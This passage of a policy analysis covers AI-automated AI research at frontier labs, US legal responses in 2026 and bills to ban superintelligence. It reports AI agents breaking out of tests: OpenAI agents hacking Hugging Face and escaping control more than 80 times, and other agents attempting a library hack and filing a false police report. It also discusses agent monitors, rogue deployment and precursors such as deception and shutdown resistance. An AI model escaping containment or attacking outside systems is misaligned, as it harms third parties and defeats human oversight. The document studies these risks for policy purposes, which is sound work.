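With the same chips, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so the labor must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times the labor, as if researchers could do ten days of work each day. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra argues that if better models then speed up the researchers further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

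METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. In one experiment, the company asked AI agents to work out how far a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

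The main reason to doubt that this will continue is that AI's judgment is improving less than its technical skill. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measure of how long a task models can complete. AI kept improving rapidly at work that a computer can check. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best when success is quick to confirm, and it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was good.

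Anthropic has some narrow evidence that its models' judgment is improving. The company found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time, so following them would often have replaced a good decision with a worse one.

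A one-off discovery can also look like a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Such a method produces rapid gains until developers have used up most of its potential, and finding another depends on luck as well as research effort.

Cotra's square-root formula and Amdahl's law also give very different forecasts. Under Amdahl's law, the 100-day project could never go more than 3.3 times as fast, because its experiments take 30 days however clever the researchers are. Under Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in labor makes discovery ten times as fast, and the speedup has no upper limit. The formula assumes that better thinking can partly replace experiments, for example by helping researchers pick more informative ones. That is probably true up to a point, but nobody knows how much experimentation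 it can replace.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. Recent evidence made him much more confident about the first stage. On the second, the doubling that has already happened rules out the strictest view, that extra labor is useless without extra chips, but a chip shortage could still slow progress later. He became only slightly more confident about the third. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but thinks that accelerating progress afterward "could go either way".

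That reading seems reasonable. AI is clearly speeding up some work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and has probably sped up Anthropic's overall progress, but there is no proof yet that the gains will compound. Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the pace didn't keep accelerating, and he doubts society could cope with that. His point weakens a common reason for delaying regulation, because regulators can worry about three years' worth of new abilities arriving in one year without believing in an intelligence explosion.

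### Harm to outsiders during a test

A lab's internal AI can hurt people even if it isn't improving itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated broke into Hugging Face. The agents were not part of a consumer product, and no customer had asked them to do it. The incident has led to lawsuits.

The attack happened during testing, which release-based rules rely on to keep the public safe. The test itself put outsiders at risk, and a ban on releasing the model would not have prevented that.

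The break-in was a failure to contain AI agents, not an example of AI building better AI. Cotra considers METR's findings on acceleration much bigger news about AI risk. The break-in may be more useful evidence for a legislator, because it had an identifiable victim and doesn't depend on a redacted estimate.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

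People can watch only a tiny part of what such agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. Many may have been harmless mistakes. A second system reviews agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. If both systems miss the same kind of problem, human reviewers probably won't discover it from those 50.

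### Outside assessors

METR had unusually broad access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of AI-led research.

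METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. However, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material was important to a finding, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. If METR had lacked these rights, the public might have seen a reassuring report and not known that anything was missing.

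Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill. METR discloses that several labs have given it access to models and free use of them, both of which it needs for its work. An assessor who publishes unwelcome findings may not be invited back. A lab with something to hide doesn't have to invite anyone, so the labs the public knows least about could remain the least examined.

### Which legal duties the evidence supports

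The evidence is strong enough to justify requiring labs to report on internal use. Anthropic's most capable model for research work was unavailable to the public, and unreleased agents at OpenAI harmed an outside company. A useful report would list the most capable models in use, the systems they can reach and any serious incidents. It should include small models if they do AI research, because an efficient successor may fall below a compute threshold.

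Requiring notice of research automation is also easy to justify, since Anthropic and OpenAI already collect the data. Annual notice would be too slow, because AI-led work at Anthropic rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent by August. The law would need to specify a common measure, because nobody can compare Anthropic's share of tasks with OpenAI's agent workdays. Epoch AI's six levels of automation could be a starting point, with outsiders checking a sample of the grades. Labs should also report how much their overall progress has sped up, since even a high level of automation may speed it up only slightly if chips are the bottleneck.

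The argument for outside assessors is that Anthropic's public and private accounts differ, and that all these measures are flexible enough for a lab to choose the one that makes it look most cautious to regulators or most advanced to investors. The law could let assessors give the government an unredacted report and the public a version without trade secrets. That would address Anthropic's concern about helping competitors, as long as the government could keep the full report secure. Some proposals since September would make embedded evaluators mandatory.

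These duties would be worthwhile even if Cotra is wrong about the next year, because they cost little compared with a frontier lab's budget and would help show whether Cotra or Amdahl's law is the better guide. The image-generator start-up and the health-app firm would have nothing to report, because neither uses AI to build frontier models. A company that aims at superintelligence and sells nothing would have to report if the duties depended on its research rather than its revenue.

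This evidence alone does not justify stricter rules, such as licensing automated research, limiting its pace or banning it. Those rules would make sense only if slowing down did more good than harm. Deciding that requires judging whether the acceleration will continue, whether safety research can keep up, and whether developers elsewhere would take the lead and be less careful. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on keeping AI under control. If so, slowing all automated research would also slow some safety research.

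Requiring human approval for each new generation of AI is a less drastic option, but it depends on whether people would understand what they were approving. Ginns and colleagues propose a system in which AI systems do research in a sealed environment, a second company's AI checks their riskier actions, and a person must approve every successor. They tested the design on paper against five imagined incidents and found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. A trial in a working lab would provide much better evidence and show how much the approvals slowed research.

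## June to November 2026: existing US laws applied to frontier labs

In 2026 no federal statute required a lab to report on its internal models or to let outside assessors in. Officials who wanted to act on frontier labs had to rely on voluntary cooperation or on laws written for other purposes. From June to November, the White House asked for early access to new models, the Commerce Department used export law to force two models off the market, the FTC demanded documents from two labs, and California sued one.

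### Voluntary access before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. It tells the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A lab can ask officials whether a model it is developing qualifies. It can then give them access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the administration pulled that draft on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American labs back in competition with Chinese ones.

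The order explicitly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. According to an article in the online law journal Just Security, the order couldn't have done so anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow a permit system and courts would have quickly blocked one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the reviews are too short to find the risks.

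The criteria look narrow for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because a model that could do an AI researcher's job but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify. The 30-day review period also runs up to the date when the lab plans to share the model, so a model that the lab keeps to itself has no review period. The order sets no deadline for officials to answer a lab's question and gives the lab no legal right to challenge the answer.

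Outsiders can't judge how the arrangement works. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it excludes open models, including advanced Chinese ones, whose developers were unlikely to volunteer anyway. In mid-October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

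Conner still describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. A voluntary program can work like a licensing system if labs expect trouble for refusing to take part, and the Commerce Department had given them reason to expect that in June.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Export controls normally stop American companies from sending sensitive goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without a license. They also apply inside the United States, where sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export".

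On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Presumably it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on June 30, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and customers got the models back the next day.

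Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, so outside lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. According to Cyber Security News, it cited a power to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, along with a section of the export regulations.

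The reason for the order is also disputed. According to the letter, obtained by Reuters and described in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, the government was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways of getting around the models' safety controls, which the company considered minor and common to other labs' models. Both accounts could be true, since foreign spies could use such workarounds. But if other models had the same weakness, it is hard to see why only Anthropic received a letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

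The license requirement extended to foreign nationals whom Anthropic employs, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce could presumably send a similar letter about a lab's unreleased model, and the lab's foreign researchers would need a license to work on it. Their American colleagues could continue their work, and the model could keep running experiments. Export law controls who gets access to a technology. It doesn't require the owner to test, monitor or contain it, so a license requirement would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment in July.

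Export controls also have little effect once a developer has published a model's weights, although Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The letter probably also affected labs that never received one, because they had seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). That same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had become an involuntary approval system. The order's wording had not changed.

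### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception means misleading consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Neither test is specific to AI or depends on a model's size or a company's revenue.

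News of the FTC's inquiry into AI labs came on September 30, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC had begun the inquiry over the summer, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena runs to 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

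These demands let the FTC see a lab's internal records without the lab's consent, which the executive order can't do. The agency can then compare the records with the lab's public statements. Suppose a lab advertises that it monitors its AI agents around the clock, but its records show that the monitoring was off for weeks. The FTC would have an ordinary deception case if the claim mattered to customers, even if the agents were never on sale.

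A lab that made no promises about its research would be much harder to accuse of deception. The FTC would have to show that the research was unfair by proving a likely injury to consumers. The unfairness standard covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the agency can act before anyone gets hurt. But it would need evidence of a specific danger, and experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. An inquiry can still change a company's behavior before it produces any ruling. Curi notes that Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors on the day of the testimony demand, has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

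### California's lawsuit over research

States had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a chatbot that the public uses. At least eight have alleged that it harmed children or gave dangerous advice (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Florida, which describes its suit as the first by a state, accuses the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while hiding its risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

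California's case concerns experimental models that were not for sale. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16 under two general laws that long predate frontier AI.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while leaving safeguards off its experimental models and overlooking signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. The company told Attorney General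 Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The other law is public nuisance, which deals with dangers to the community at large. According to the complaint, governments, businesses and ordinary internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. Public nuisance law suits internal research better than the FTC's powers do, because the people in danger don't have to be OpenAI's customers. The complaint also cites recursive self-improvement as a reason oversight of development is becoming more urgent.

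Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. Singling out one company is a weakness of regulating through lawsuits. If Bonta wins, the judge could impose detailed conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, but those conditions would not bind Anthropic or Google.

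Four days earlier, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed a private suit against more of the industry. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups may have more trouble than Bonta, because private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves.

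Both suits depend heavily on harm that has already happened. A court can order a company to end a continuing danger, and 80 escapes are good evidence of one. Before the first escape, Bonta would have had little as evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements and other people's predictions. Even after the attack, California took almost four months to sue, and a judgment could take far longer.

### What these laws can do about unreleased models

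All four measures could apply to a large lab that uses an unreleased model for AI research. The lab could offer the model for review under the executive order, but it doesn't have to. Commerce could restrict which employees work on the model, the FTC could demand records, and California could sue if the model attacked someone. But none of these measures gives officials a clear basis for stepping in before something goes wrong, such as by requiring human approval of each new generation of the model.

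Consumer law is weakest against a company that pursues superintelligence but sells nothing, because it has no customers to mislead or injure. Securities law would cover any false promises to its investors. An export-control letter could affect the company, since giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export even without a sale. But the Commerce Department would first have to know that the model existed, and a company that employed only Americans could continue its research. A state could also sue for public nuisance, which doesn't require customers, but without an incident it would have to persuade a judge that a system nobody outside the company had seen was an unacceptable danger to the public.

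### Should governments keep relying on existing law?

Existing law can be used immediately. Lutnick's letter took effect on the day he sent it, whereas Congress can spend years on a bill. Broad laws can also cover events that legislators didn't foresee, which is why Bonta could sue under California law after hundreds of AI agents broke out of a test.

The James Madison Institute adds that no new agency is needed, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily shared models since 2024, and labs could agree to share any model with significantly new abilities a few weeks before release. The institute warns that whoever is in power will eventually use a mandatory checkpoint as a political weapon.

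That last warning is reasonable, but the June episode suggests that the danger exists even without a licensing law. Just Security reports speculation that the government targeted Anthropic because of an earlier dispute, in which the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Without published reasons or criteria, the public can't tell whether the speculation is fair. De Mooy (2026) similarly criticizes the secrecy of the August framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

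The government's authority is uncertain too. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Congressman Liccardo's office questioned what appeared to be a significant new use of export law. The order ended before courts had much chance to consider it. There may also be a free-speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do.

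Even Anthropic would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Olaizola Rosenblat argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the executive order already contains the framework for a workable system but wrongly leaves participation optional. Mandatory participation would fix only part of the problem, because the review would still focus on hacking and on models that a lab plans to share.

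The case for a new statute is strongest for research that hasn't harmed anyone, because existing law covers it least. Consumer law would still help enforce such a statute. California's Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another law as an unfair practice, so if a statute set standards for testing dangerous models, Attorney General Bonta could sue a lab for breaking them without waiting for an attack.

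## October 2025 to November 2026: bills to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI

Existing American law does little about dangerous AI research until someone is hurt. Between October 2025 and November 2026, campaigners and then legislators in the United States and Britain proposed banning some of that research.

### The October 2025 statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until building superintelligence had "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that companies could do it "safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, organized the statement.

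According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the call for a superintelligence ban, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories. Opposition to superintelligence doesn't follow party lines, though the signatures are poor evidence of what the general public thinks.

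The 2023 letter had asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which would have delayed the next version of a product people were already using. The 2025 statement does not ask for limits on products. Its preamble distinguishes AI "tools", which may bring health and prosperity, from systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That threshold is so high that a model that outperformed every living scientist but wrote worse novels than the best novelists might not meet it.

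The conditions for lifting the ban are vaguer. The statement doesn't specify which scientists have to agree, or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature would show public buy-in. A statute would have to settle these questions, though a short petition can leave them open. Scientists would also have to agree that a system was safe before anyone had built it, which would require either a much better theory of how to control AI or convincing evidence from weaker systems. Critics could fairly call this a permanent ban in practice. Supporters would answer that the burden of proof belongs with the companies that want to build superintelligence.

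### The three parts of S. 5493

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The Senate version is S. 5493. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a new federal department, and each part covers a different set of systems.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the permanent ban covers superintelligence. The bill defines this as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

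The ban also covers weaker systems that show at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason, quoting the bill, reports that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and one concerning hacking into computers. Roll Call adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing or funding such a system, or deploying it "internally or externally".

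Those verbs make the ban unusually broad. Most of the laws in earlier sections apply to developers, but S. 5493 would also apply to an investor who paid for a banned system or a university that kept a copy of one. It also explicitly covers internal deployment, while the EU's AI Act leaves unclear whether it does.

The pause would cover "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by rushing out weak rules.

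The compute threshold is also low for a bill that would impose a pause. It equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and many companies well behind the frontier can afford a training run of that size. Covering too many models does limited damage in Europe, where the main consequences are notification and testing, but S. 5493 would make those companies stop work.

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would take over after the pause. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as a national bank needs one from a federal regulator. Companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

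Under the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They also propose a "corporate death penalty," a phrase that usually means a court or regulator dissolves the company.

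Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Some lab employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

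### How the bill changed in September

The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published when they announced the bill differs from the text they introduced in ways that affect which systems would be illegal.

The summary's definition of superintelligence included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The introduced bill's definition is narrower, as Stan and Cappelletti describe it. Both say a system must exceed human performance, and Stan says it must do so across most domains or tasks.

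The treatment of dangerous abilities became stricter between the summary and the introduced bill. Under the summary, the new agency would watch for abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and supervise their removal, so a lab could apparently repair a model and keep it. The accompanying press release listed systems with such abilities among the things to ban, and the introduced bill, with its six precursors, does the same. The summary also did not define "advanced AI", and the sponsors later supplied the figure of 10^25.

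Overall, the ban probably expanded. A system able to outthink people in most domains would almost certainly show one of the six precursors first, so its legality would usually depend on the precursor list rather than the definition of superintelligence.

### Better than which humans, at what?

Any definition that compares AI with people needs a list of tasks, a group of people and a passing score. Suppose officials test a model on 100 tasks. It does better than a typical adult on 45, equally well on 25 and worse on 30. The definitions in circulation give different results:

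| Definition | Test | Is the invented model superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders–Casar summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Probably, since it matches or exceeds on 70 |
| S. 5493 as introduced | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks | No, since it exceeds on only 45 |
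| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks, works autonomously for long periods, and could change itself in ways that might escape control | Only if it also has the other two traits |

Now suppose the officials add 20 programming tasks, and the model beats a typical adult at all of them. It now exceeds human performance on 65 of 120 tasks, or 54 percent, so S. 5493 bans it even though the model hasn't changed. If the officials compared it with professional programmers instead, it might lose on most of the new tasks and become legal again. A statute could fix the tasks and the comparison group in advance, but labs would then know exactly which tasks to make their models fail.

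Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If Brockman was right, the word "match" in the summary's definition would have brought Astra under the ban. The definition in the introduced bill gives OpenAI a better argument about superintelligence, but not about the precursors.

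The other half of the definition, about destroying or disempowering humanity, avoids the question of which humans to compare the AI with, but it is very hard to test. A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, objects to proposals that define the forbidden AI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Such a law couldn't operate until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. S. 5493 largely avoids this problem because it refers to what a system is capable of. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that an AI could overpower humanity without letting it try, so the trial would depend on experts' predictions.

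The essay's solution is to ban precursor capabilities, and to define them as precisely as nuclear treaties define the material for a bomb. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. S. 5493 does target precursors, but "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research is nothing like that precise. It could mean at least three things:

- The system can automate *some* AI research. A coding assistant that writes and runs one experiment would be illegal.
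- The system can automate *most* AI research. This needs a way of counting tasks, and labs currently count in different ways.
- The system can do *all* of it, from choosing the question to training the successor. By Anthropic's own grading in August 2026, no category of its work had reached that level.

Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks that month, so Claude would be illegal under the first reading and legal under the third. The phrase "greatly accelerate" has no numerical threshold either. A prosecutor could argue that it covers METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and a defense lawyer could argue that doubling is too small an increase to qualify.

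### Does the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would cover today's models, citing the sponsors' own press release. The release stated that these models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's precursor list, so if the sponsors' description is accurate, the bill would make it a crime to possess those models. Reason's broader complaint is that the bill punishes people for what a system could do, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

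Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. This standard is reasonable when the rule is clear, and here it would prevent a lab from protecting itself by refusing to run the tests that would confirm its suspicions. It is much harsher when the rule is unclear, because an engineer who knows that a model speeds up her colleagues' research also knows there is some risk that a court will call the speedup great.

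The sponsors have not answered Reason point by point, but their public statements contain a serious reply. Sanders compares AI development to driving toward a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." A ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late, since the system might resist being shut down. The law therefore has to apply earlier, which means covering some systems that haven't yet hurt anyone. Other laws already prohibit dangerous acts before anyone is harmed, such as building a nuclear weapon.

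The sponsors can also argue that the danger has already begun. The announcement cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems, and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its own breach. It also quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development", and by Anthropic to pause or delay new models if the technology got ahead of their safeguards. The sponsors think that has happened and that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. Casar told reporters that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

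This reply justifies an early ban, but not one as broad as the bill's. Reason's reading is the more natural one for the wording it quotes. Under that wording, the precursor ban depends on a system's capacity, applies to systems of any size that display a listed trait, and isn't limited to future models.

That reading also makes the rest of the bill hard to understand. The bill would pause work on advanced AI until a department can write rules for it, and would offer charters to companies that build and sell it. Those provisions make little sense if the leading models are permanently illegal. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors probably meant to stop development from going much further, but drafted a list that describes the point it had already reached.

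Several changes could fix the bill. The automation trait could cover only systems that can complete a whole cycle of AI research, from proposing a change to training the successor, without a person making any of the main decisions. The bill could also ban running such a cycle rather than owning a system that might be capable of it. Traits such as hacking need a threshold, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help. Labs that find a trait in a system could get a fixed period to remove it under supervision, as in the September 3 summary. These changes would make the ban less certain to take effect in time, because a lab could work right up to the limit. But a law that nobody can follow without closing the whole industry is unlikely to pass.

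### Two narrower American proposals

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that recursively self-improve, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. It would also ban models that, without human involvement, rewrite their main goals or the controls used to contain them and shut them down. Both kinds of model would stay illegal until the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency approved the work. Khanna had released a summary but no bill when Stan wrote on September 29, so the exact definitions were still unknown.

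The summary describes a system in which a new agency would license the training and release of models, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for kill switches and for test environments with no internet connection. Employees who disabled safeguards or activity logs would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Companies would have to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna based the plan on talks with safety groups, including METR, rather than on what AI executives had asked for.

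Khanna's proposal has several advantages over S. 5493. A model that can do research but is used to summarize contracts doesn't appear to violate it. Self-improvement could resume once the agency was satisfied. The summary's rules on logs and containment deal with what went wrong at OpenAI in July. The proposal also puts auditors where the research happens, so the agency wouldn't have to rely on a lab to report itself.

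The phrase "recursively self-improve" is ambiguous. Suppose AI agents propose, build and test a thousand changes to a model, and once a month a manager approves the batch without reading it. Her approval would make the project legal if the ban covers only loops with no human in them, but a ban on any loop in which AI does a large part of the work would probably cover what Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Khanna's drafters will have to decide how much a person must understand and control before the loop counts as human-led.

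Casar has proposed an even narrower bill. In early November 2026, a day after METR published its assessment, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. The bill has no text yet. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, which doesn't define RSI.

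A separate bill on recursive self-improvement is a good idea because legislators could debate that danger without also debating a cabinet department. But if Casar copies the automation precursor from S. 5493, his bill will be just as broad as S. 5493 where it matters most. A definition based on what the AI does unsupervised would be better, and would also work in Khanna's bill.

### The British bill

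In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presented it and the Sanders–Casar proposal as responses to fears about AI escaping human control. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

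ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence and let the government monitor and restrict its precursors. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would create new criminal offenses, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a global ban.

The British definition covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It doesn't compare AI with human intelligence, so officials wouldn't need a list of tasks or a typical adult to compare it with. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool, and the definition reflects that concern with control.

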